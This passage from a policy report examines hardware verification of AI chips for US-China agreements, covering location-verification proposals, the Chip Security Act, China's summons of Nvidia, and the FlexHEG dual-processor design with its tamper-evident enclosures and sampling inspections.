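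The two countries would also have to agree on who controls the landmarks. IAPS warns that China's armed forces could physically tamper with landmarks inside China. China would be reluctant to connect an American-controlled computer to a data centre full of its accelerators. The two states could each install a landmark, side by side, and investigate when the readings differ. The landmarks would need a link that carried only the random number and the signed reply. A neutral operator could run the landmarks instead, but BIS could not be the one to certify it.

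Chipmakers in each country could certify chips that do not exist, so the two states should not rely entirely on the makers' lists. Representatives of both could watch a new accelerator being switched on and record its public key. This would require a visit whenever a large batch arrived, but later checks could be remote.

Under a treaty, the location reports would also have to go to someone other than BIS, because BIS investigates how Chinese companies got their chips. A shared body could receive the reports instead and tell the two governments only how many of the declared chips at each site had responded.

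American data centres would have to accept the same checks, including landmarks that China trusted. Huawei would have to add the feature to its Ascend chips, which the unsigned design note does not cover.

Missing replies would be routine because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in an American computing centre, where operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 annually. If a treaty accepted every report of a broken chip, the host could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore want to see the discarded chips, or at least a random sample of them.

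A treaty may also face a more determined opponent than export enforcement does. IAPS places treaty verification in its most difficult category, in which attackers spend heavily and do not mind being discovered. That may be too pessimistic for a state that wants the agreement to survive, since getting caught could end it. But such a state could still spend far more than a smuggler on extracting keys or building decoys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it will take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think export enforcement could begin using it in about a year.

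### Chips that nobody declares

Even a perfect system would measure only one of the quantities in this sum:

undeclared chips = chips made or imported − chips scrapped or exported − chips declared

Suppose China declares 500,000 Ascend accelerators and all of them answer from the right sites. The United States would get the same replies whether China had 500,000 accelerators or 700,000.

In export enforcement, sales records partly fill this gap. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to customers in Malaysia and only 9,000 responded to location checks, officials would know that 1,000 were missing and could start by investigating the buyers. A treaty could use Nvidia's production records in the same way. Every chip the company had made would have to respond, appear on a list of scrapped chips or count as missing. The hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China would then count as missing, but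 so would any chip too old to support location checks. The records would not show where the missing chips were.

To check each other's chips, China would have to trust Nvidia's records and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. If Huawei left a batch of chips off its list, location verification would not detect the omission. An agreement would therefore need an independent way to count the chips that factories produce.

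Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to draw on a much broader range of information about each state. For AI chips, that information could include factory output, purchases of high-bandwidth memory and satellite images of buildings that use a lot of power.

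Location checks would still make the search for hidden chips easier. If a state could not move declared accelerators undetected, a secret data centre would need undeclared ones. Investigators could then concentrate on factories, smuggling routes and chips made before the agreement.

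## Whether chip-tracking proposals have turned China against verification

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, citing American plans to track exported chips as one of its reasons. The plans probably made Chinese officials more openly suspicious of American chips. There is much less evidence that the plans turned China against verification under an agreement. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, and its officials objected to features that only the United States would control.

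### From the first bill to the summons

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also have required the department to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that this could lead to chips the government could slow down or switch off.

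In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices and software. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems instead.

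The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its notice. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and provide supporting documents. The notice did not name the experts or any bill, and it contained no technical evidence of a backdoor.

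A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can come before a formal cybersecurity review. In May 2023, the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a review that had begun less than two months earlier, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Many private companies also became wary of Micron. Geopolitechs expected that Nvidia could face the same treatment if it failed to satisfy the regulator and the United States kept promoting location verification.

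Nvidia replied on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The authorities usually hid the devices in the packaging, but sometimes inside the servers.

Those trackers have little in common technically with location verification, because they are separate devices that follow a box and provide no evidence about the chip inside it. The report about them also cannot explain the summons, which came earlier. But it gave Chinese buyers a documented case of American officials hiding something in exported hardware, which the regulator's notice had not provided.

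### What the bill would require

The bill has become less demanding since May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

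| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, within one year | The same, but only as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory within 180 days | Mandatory within one year | At the department's discretion |
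| Stronger features | Study within one year, after which the department must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years, after which the department may require them | Same as the March version |

The June amendment lists several mechanisms the Commerce Department could accept. Auditors could visit the data centre periodically. An American company, or another organisation the department considered reliable, could certify that it still had all its chips. The chips could use secure software or firmware to answer timed signals from a trusted landmark server. The department could also approve other methods that showed "with significant confidence" that nobody had diverted a chip.

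The Secretary of Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to certify that it still controlled its chips, while a little-known reseller might have to use timed signals. The Act could therefore take full effect without adding a verification feature to every exported chip.

If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, the department would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The main requirement would take effect by the end of 2027. Stronger features might not become mandatory until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to study them and another two to act.

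The department could also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and make companies supply the information. It could waive the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The requirement covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so it appears to include H200s that the United States has licensed for China. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. A Chinese company that bought its chips legally might have to accept American audits or location checks, and China would get no right to check American data centres.

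### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

The June amendment states that it does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct the Secretary to require location features that need physical hardware changes, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

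Under the amendment's wording, the Act would not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not bar the Secretary from requiring one. The same part of the amendment preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the wording as an explicit ban.

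The June amendment is still an important change from the May 2025 bill because it no longer orders a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The department could, however, examine other ways to prevent unauthorised use. The change would probably reassure an American company, but less so a Chinese official who thought the US government might add a kill switch later.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has given Chinese officials another reason for doubt. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Depending on the design, whoever issued the licences might be able to disable a chip by refusing to renew its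 licence.

### The argument in the United States

Supporters mainly present the bill as a measure against smuggling. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. It argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale unless technology helps companies detect it.

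Supporters also say better tracking would let the United States export more chips to friendly countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without such tracking, the government must either tolerate smuggling or restrict sales to whole regions, which encourages those regions to buy Chinese chips. The May 2025 bill included a similar promise of more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partners.

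Nvidia's fullest public response is the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company says a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

Nvidia also draws a parallel with the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the existence of government access was enough to damage users' confidence.

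These are strong arguments against kill switches, but they apply less well to location verification. A program that answers a timed signal does not need to be able to stop the chip or read its data. Nvidia itself says that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this sentence in defence of the bill without the word "optional". The omission matters because a feature that a buyer must run to receive American chips is not optional, even if the buyer controls the software.

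The Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June amendment does not guarantee this, because the Commerce Department could demand information for its register whether or not it suspected anyone. Under the amendment, the department should be flexible in countries whose laws restrict the transfer of data abroad, but the details are left to later regulations.

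The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations wanted the technology tested at a global scale first, and pointed out that some data centres are not connected to outside networks. The bill now allows those sites to use audits or certification instead.

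Foster said that Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private, telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that Nvidia could build the feature, not that the feature would stop smugglers.

These arguments concern smugglers, American companies and buyers in friendly countries. They do not address Chinese confidence in verification, which is understandable for a bill about export enforcement. As a result, nobody in the debate had much reason to choose features or wording that would be easy to reuse in negotiations with China.

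### The bill's progress and Beijing's response

Huizenga tried unsuccessfully to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill in August 2025. Support grew in March 2026, after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder over the alleged smuggling scheme, a case that gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

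In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race". That description was unhelpful to anyone who hoped to offer China the same technology later.

In July 2026, Senate negotiators prepared to add the bill and two others to the defence bill. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected, and its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu's quoted remarks concern markets, Chinese companies and supply chains, and do not mention backdoors or location tracking.

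Both American parties became more hostile to Nvidia in November 2026, during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying and the company's dealings with Megaspeed. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that tighter controls might have enough support to survive a presidential veto. Some still objected, including Tiahrt (2026), whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* argued for keeping such measures out of the defence bill to protect the American AI chip industry.

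Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress was expected to release the final text within days. The Chip Security Act is therefore close to becoming law, but its final terms could differ from the June amendment.

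If the measures pass together, China would face a tracking requirement and a ban on Blackwell-class chips in the same law. Chinese officials would then find it even harder to separate location verification from the policy of denying China advanced chips.

### What the Chinese reactions establish

The regulator's notice is the best evidence that the American proposals influenced China. The regulator chose to mention the proposals, and it acted about a week after the White House endorsed location verification. Geopolitechs considers the proposals the regulator's key reason for stepping in, and says this made the case different from China's earlier actions against American chip companies.

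The notice also grouped location tracking with remote shutdown, although a timed signal cannot disable a chip. American proposals gave some basis for linking the two. The May 2025 bill combined a location requirement with a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips, and American researchers had suggested using location reports to find and deactivate smuggled ones. A Chinese official who read these proposals could reasonably have concluded that tracking was the first step towards remote control.

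However, the regulator might have wanted to discourage H20 purchases anyway and used the American proposals as a justification. China was trying to build up its own chip industry, and the Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips ten days before the summons. US officials had recently described the H20 as far from advanced and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth in China. In August 2025, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster complained that the H20 was unsafe, but also that it was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, two complaints unrelated to tracking.

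China's later treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence of commercial motives. The reported condition that buyers also take Chinese chips would help Huawei but do little to protect a data centre from a backdoor in the American ones. If officials had believed Nvidia could disable its chips at will, they would more likely have kept them out of important facilities altogether.

The summons may also have been partly a bargaining move. It came during trade talks, soon after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume. American officials presented the resumption as a concession, while China's Ministry of Commerce denied asking for it. A public complaint about the chip's security would have supported the ministry's position that China did not need the chip. This is an inference from the timing. No Chinese official has described the summons that way.

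Chinese concern about American chips also predates the tracking proposals. The Micron review came two years before the Chip Security Act, and the regulator justified it in similar terms, as preventing security risks from product vulnerabilities. Some of the distrust would therefore have existed without the Act. Other American practices have probably added to it, including the hidden trackers and the requirement that H200s pass through a US laboratory before reaching China.

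The regulator most likely had several motives for the summons. The tracking proposals gave it a specific and recent reason to act on existing doubts, at a time when acting also suited Chinese industrial policy. The proposals probably affected the timing and wording of the summons more than China's underlying willingness to depend on American chips.

### From distrust of a chip to distrust of a treaty

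None of this shows what China would accept in an agreement. The regulator was responding to features under American control, and a government could reject those and, without contradicting itself, accept features it had helped design for a treaty.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported verification in that form. In September 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and several Chinese colleagues signed a joint statement with Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice. It called for research into verification methods that protect secrets and might eventually let states check each other's claims about AI safety. The signatories did not speak for the Chinese government, and they signed eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress. The statement therefore shows that some influential people in China accepted the idea at the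 time, but not whether they still do.

Whether tracking proposals have harmed verification depends on what has happened to such people since. They might now find it harder to recommend on-chip features to officials, because a Chinese regulator has publicly linked tracking to backdoors. An official who endorsed a similar feature in a treaty would have to explain why it was safe when the H20 was suspect. This seems plausible even if the regulator used the American proposals as a pretext, because opponents of an agreement could still quote its notice.

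But the damage may be reversible. Within months of warning about the H20, Beijing was approving some imports of the more powerful H200, so Chinese officials evidently did not see the suspicion as a permanent reason to avoid Nvidia's products. They might also reconsider verification if an agreement offered China something valuable.

### Whether enforcement could prepare the way for a treaty

Some researchers expect export enforcement to help verification. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the FlexHEG design, expect enforcement to help pay for the secure hardware. A location system like the one IAPS studied could be strengthened for use between states once it worked against smugglers. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department should be required to keep its proposed register, because records of chip locations could later be very useful for verifying a treaty.

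Enforcement would also let Chinese experts examine a working system instead of guessing what a proposed one might do. If Nvidia published its location software and researchers found no hidden functions, that might ease some of the fears in the regulator's notice.

However, the current bill would develop only part of what a treaty needs. In making it more acceptable to American companies, its drafters removed some of the parts most relevant to a treaty. The May 2025 bill ordered a study of workload verification, which the June amendment no longer mentions. The amendment also does not direct the Commerce Department to require hardware changes for location verification, so it offers little incentive to build the tamper-resistant hardware that FlexHEG would use.

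If the department let most companies rely on audits and certificates, the Act might not advance on-chip technology at all. The Act's expected cost suggests a modest programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the March version, the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no money for developing verification technology, which companies would mainly have to do themselves.

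The register would also be of limited use for a treaty because it would leave out Huawei's chips and every chip inside the United States, and China would have no part in maintaining it. It could help American officials estimate how many chips China should declare, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a shared record.

The enforcement route is therefore most convincing for location software and for running landmark servers. It is much less convincing for measuring computation, which the bill would hardly advance, or for building Chinese trust, which the bill has probably made harder.

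### Evidence that would separate the explanations

China's treatment of other American chips would help show whether it is concerned about tracking or about Nvidia in particular. The Chip Security Act would also apply to AMD's accelerators. If Chinese regulators demanded the same explanations from AMD as from Nvidia after the Act passed, the law would be more likely to explain the demands than Nvidia's size or its importance in trade talks.

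Beijing's response to the Act's different mechanisms would also help show why it objects. Suppose the Commerce Department allowed one Chinese buyer of H200s to use audits and required another to use timed signals. If Beijing accepted audits by an outside company but blocked chips with location software, that would suggest it fears on-chip features specifically. If it rejected both, it would more likely be objecting to American oversight in general. If it accepted either whenever Chinese chips were scarce, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

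Researchers could also compare Chinese technical and policy writing from before and after July 2025. If support fell for on-chip verification but not for inspectors or jointly built devices, that would fit the claim that the tracking proposals had damaged support for on-chip tools in particular. A decline across every kind of verification would point to a broader cause, such as worsening relations. Private interviews might be more reliable than published articles, because authors in China may hesitate to contradict a regulator in print.

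The most direct test would be to offer Chinese experts the same location feature under two sets of rules. Under the first, Nvidia would hold the keys and the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports. Under the second, both countries would hold keys, receive reports and check each other's chips, including Huawei's. If the experts objected only to the first, the main problem would be who controls the feature, and negotiators could address that through the design. If they also rejected the second and cited the American tracking laws as the reason, that would be much better evidence than the H20 summons that enforcement has made the technology harder to use in a treaty.

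## Security hardware that both countries could design, build and check

The United States and China could probably each make a small security processor for the other's engineers to check. Protecting that processor from the country that holds the chips is much harder. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is the most developed proposal for doing both. It would move control of the keys and reports from Nvidia and Huawei to a device that neither country controls alone.

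### How a FlexHEG device works

A FlexHEG device is a sealed enclosure containing an accelerator, its memory and a small guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues place the guarantee processor between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing between them. It checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. The design and source code would be public.

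Sensors in the enclosure detect attempts to open it. One type is a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. If the sensors detect a break, the device erases its keys, so it can no longer sign anything.

A stricter version would also destroy the accelerator. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest discharging capacitors into the chip or igniting a reactive material on its surface. The destruction mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

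A US-China agreement might not need the stricter version. A device that only verifies lets its owner run any program and reports whether the work complied. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering is sufficient for this. Destruction is necessary only if the device must also guarantee the accelerator's future behavior. China would probably find a verification-only device much easier to accept, because it would have no declared means of disabling the accelerator.

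### Counting one training run across many chips

To check a compute threshold, the guarantee processors must add up the work of thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. A simple running total would count some of it twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

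In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate entry for every accelerator. It sends the whole list with each message, and the recipient keeps the higher of the two figures for each entry. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips normally exchange.

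A developer might try to avoid the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. The devices could require an auditor to approve large files from outside, or make the developer wait before using them. If each run could use up to 10^26 operations and each restart required a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would involve more than two years of waiting.

The guarantee processor also has to track how much work its accelerator has done. It could read the accelerator's counters, examine its instructions or estimate the work from its power use. It could also repeat a random sample of the calculations to catch false readings. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 processing units they count in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

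### Three routes to a trusted design

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes three ways for rival states to get hardware they trust. They could review an existing design, create a new one together, or combine overlapping parts from each side.

Reviewing an existing design would probably be fastest. But commercial security processors are poor candidates because their makers often build them into other proprietary systems and rush them to market, and because buyers struggle to judge their security. Aarne and Petrie prefer open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which Google helped to start, and Caliptra, which came from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Both provide public designs for a root of trust.

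Neither project is a finished guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source one would take 10 to 40 person-years, perhaps starting from one of these projects. Even if the design is public, some of the finished chip remains undisclosed, because the factory converts the design into a physical layout using its own library of circuit parts, which is usually confidential. Auditors would need to compare that layout with photographs of the chip, so the two governments would have to choose factories willing to show the layout to auditors.

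Even a public design could contain a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. If American and Chinese engineers designed the processor together, they could make each other justify every choice and could publish those justifications, which were missing for the NSA's seeds. Joint design would be slower, but Aarne and Petrie think it may be necessary for the enclosure. Engineers cannot prove mathematically that a metal box will resist every drill, laser and probe, as they can prove that a small program meets its specification.

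If the two countries could not work that closely, they could write a common specification, and each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed that the United States and China would not conspire against them.

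The two countries could take different approaches to different parts. They could adapt OpenTitan for the guarantee processors, have each country manufacture its own version, and develop the enclosure together.

### Two processors that must agree

Suppose a Chinese data centre has to show that an accelerator has not taken part in any training run above 10^25 operations. Its enclosure contains an American guarantee processor, a Chinese one and a simple circuit that compares their answers. The check could work as follows:

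1. Both processors receive the same readings from the accelerator.
2. Each runs the same published program and decides whether the accelerator has complied.
3. The comparison circuit checks that the two answers are identical.
4. If they are, the processors jointly sign the answer and the device releases it.

A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to produce a false report or leak a model, so each country has to trust only its own processor. If the Chinese processor reported a forbidden run as compliant, the American processor's report would not match and the device would release nothing. If the American processor output part of a Chinese model, the Chinese processor would produce no matching message, so the comparison circuit would block it.

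The joint signature prevents either country from forging reports with a stolen key. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built a working device that splits keys this way (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017). Its 120 security chips are arranged in groups that share keys. A group's key stays secret as long as at least one of its chips is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one. The method increased the computing needed for signing by less than 1%.

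In a device with two processors, each would choose a secret number, *x*₁ or *x*₂, and calculate a public value, *Y*₁ = *x*₁*G* or *Y*₂ = *x*₂*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Working backwards from *Y* to *x* should be infeasible. The device's public key would be *Y*₁ + *Y*₂. The matching private key would be *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the processors can sign together without putting the two secrets in one place. An American agency that had copied *x*₁ could not sign a report without *x*₂.

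Each processor must commit to its value before receiving the other's. Otherwise, the American processor could wait for *Y*₂ and then announce *Y*₁ = *Z* − *Y*₂, where *Z* is a public value whose secret it holds. The two values would add up to *Z*, so the American processor could sign alone. Mavroudis and colleagues prevent this by making every chip publish a hash of its value before any chip reveals its value. A treaty device would need an equivalent method for post-quantum signatures if it had to remain secure for many years.

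The comparison circuit cannot catch every leak. A compromised processor could give the correct answer but leak information through the timing of its reply or through faint radio signals. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule would remove the timing signal, and the enclosure could block most radio signals.

### When the processors disagree

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could lock down if the two processors gave different answers. This would stop a false report, but it would also give each country a kill switch. For example, a hidden command could make the American processor give wrong answers until the accelerator stopped working. They acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk that one of them will be used to sabotage the accelerator.

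Another proposed version uses three processors, so that two can outvote the third. This works well against accidental faults, but the United States and China would have to agree on who made the third processor. Either country would win every vote if it secretly controlled that processor as well as its own.

If a guarantee processor fails, the safer design for a verification agreement would let the accelerator keep running but withhold the signed report. The accelerator's data would need a path around the failed processor, and the device would have to record when the accelerator used that path. China could then keep using its computers during a dispute but could not prove what they had done in that time. The United States could still cause trouble by making its processors fail, so the agreement should treat a missing report as a reason for a joint inspection, not as a violation.

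Some disagreements would be false alarms. If each device had one false alarm every ten years, a site with 100,000 devices would have about 27 a day. Repeating the calculation would resolve most random errors, and inspectors could replace processors whose results kept disagreeing.

### Why the enclosure still has to be trusted

Two processors that work correctly can still produce the same wrong result if both receive the same false readings. Adding a second processor therefore does not protect against a host that can open the enclosure undetected, because the host could replace the accelerator's sensors or route its data cables around the processors.

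Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, one made by each country. For accelerators in China, the United States would rely mainly on the American layer, since China would know how to open its own. China would want to examine the American layer for transmitters or other hidden equipment, but learning about the sensors might also help its engineers avoid setting them off. The enclosure would therefore have to remain secure even after both sides had studied it.

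Petrie and Aarne found four commercial security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect that states could defeat the best current enclosures, but cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a host would have to open thousands of enclosures to hide a large training run. Ansari considers probing thousands of chips individually economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor added during design or manufacture.

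Existing enclosures protect small chips, but a modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out without giving an attacker a way in. Enclosing a whole rack would be easier, but staff would have to open it whenever a chip failed. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate in the study mentioned earlier, about 28% of racks with 72 accelerators would need opening each year. Spare accelerators inside each rack would reduce the number of openings, and inspectors could attend the remaining repairs.

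### Making the processor on older production lines

The guarantee processor could probably use production technology that both countries already have. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 1/192 of a Blackwell's power is roughly 26 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's first specialised AI chip, which it began using in 2015, could perform 92 trillion and was made on a 28-nanometre process. Factories in both countries can make chips of that generation. Checking AI training would also need floating-point arithmetic, which takes more circuitry than the whole-number arithmetic Google's chip used, but there appears to be enough room for it.

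At that speed, the processor's total processing performance would be about 200, far below the 1,600 threshold for US controls on AI chips. Auditors can image older chips more reliably than leading accelerators. If each country made its own processor from a published specification, neither would have to send the other a confidential chip design before production. They would still need permission to share layouts with auditors and to exchange finished processors.

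Older technology would be less suitable for handling the accelerator's network traffic. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts the guarantee processor in the network card, and the fastest current cards carry 800 gigabits a second. As a practical compromise, an ordinary card could move and encrypt the data while the guarantee processor controlled the encryption keys and inspected samples. The two countries would then have to check that the ordinary card was not hiding traffic from the guarantee processor.

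### Fitting it to an Ascend chip

A guarantee processor that monitors data entering and leaving an accelerator depends little on how the accelerator works internally. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect the design to work with different makes of chip, including some that data centres already own. This would be especially useful for China, which could fit the device to Ascend and older Nvidia accelerators without importing new ones.

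The guarantee processor would connect differently to Nvidia and Huawei chips. In many Nvidia servers, engineers could replace the network card with the guarantee processor or plug the processor into a spare slot, where it could read the accelerator's memory. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks this kind of access, so Nvidia might have to change its firmware. Huawei's Ascend training chips have built-in network connections, so there may be no separate card to replace. The guarantee processor would have to sit on the cable between the chip and the network, and if the processor also needed to read the chip's memory, Huawei would have to help.

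Either version could miss data that moved only between neighbouring accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips through its own high-speed network, so a device at the edge of that group would not capture the traffic inside it. This may be acceptable for a limit of 10^25 operations, because the group would take about two years to reach it even if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the rate used earlier for an H100. An agreement with a much lower limit would need devices inside the group.

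Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether equipment outside a chip can verify every accelerator that lacks its own security features. A prototype on a few Ascend chips would help answer it, especially if American engineers tried to make the chips send false readings.

### Testing one device in a thousand

Even if a design is sound, a factory might not follow it. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production and that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Finished devices would go to customers at random, so that an attacker could not arrange to receive a batch with hidden flaws. Inspectors would also test about one in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly, including by trying to break into them.

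If 1,000 devices are compromised and the sampling rate is one in 1,000, the chance that inspectors test at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 63%. This formula is similar to the earlier one for opened chips. Aarne and Petrie give the correct formula and result, but a footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that inspectors test no compromised devices, which is about 37%.

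The most expensive test is photographing a chip's circuits layer by layer, and Aarne and Petrie suggest doing this for only some of the sampled devices. The table shows what happens if inspectors photograph one sampled device in ten, and how long the compromised accelerators would need to perform 10^25 operations, assuming the same speed as before.

| Compromised devices | Chance of testing at least one | Chance of photographing at least one | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
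|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3 months |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1 month |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against a large hidden training run, as long as ordinary tests can detect the alteration. If only photographs would reveal it, inspectors would need to photograph more devices. As with opened chips, sampling offers little protection against spying, since one compromised device might be enough to steal a model. It also cannot reveal tampering after delivery, so inspectors would have to examine some installed devices as well.

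### Chinese algorithms in an international security chip

The United States and China have already had a dispute over a security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), and they partly resolved it through a common standard. A TPM stores a computer's cryptographic keys and records which software the computer started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association whose founders included Intel, IBM and Microsoft, wrote the international specification. Early versions of the specification depended on particular algorithms, including RSA for signatures.

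China restricted foreign encryption products and wanted computers to use its own algorithms. In 2007 it published a separate standard for a similar chip, the trusted cryptography module, which left computer makers with two incompatible standards.

TPM 2.0, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2015, lets manufacturers choose among several algorithms, including China's SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore follow the international standard while using Chinese cryptography. This flexibility made cooperation possible, but China still wanted a national alternative and kept its own standard.

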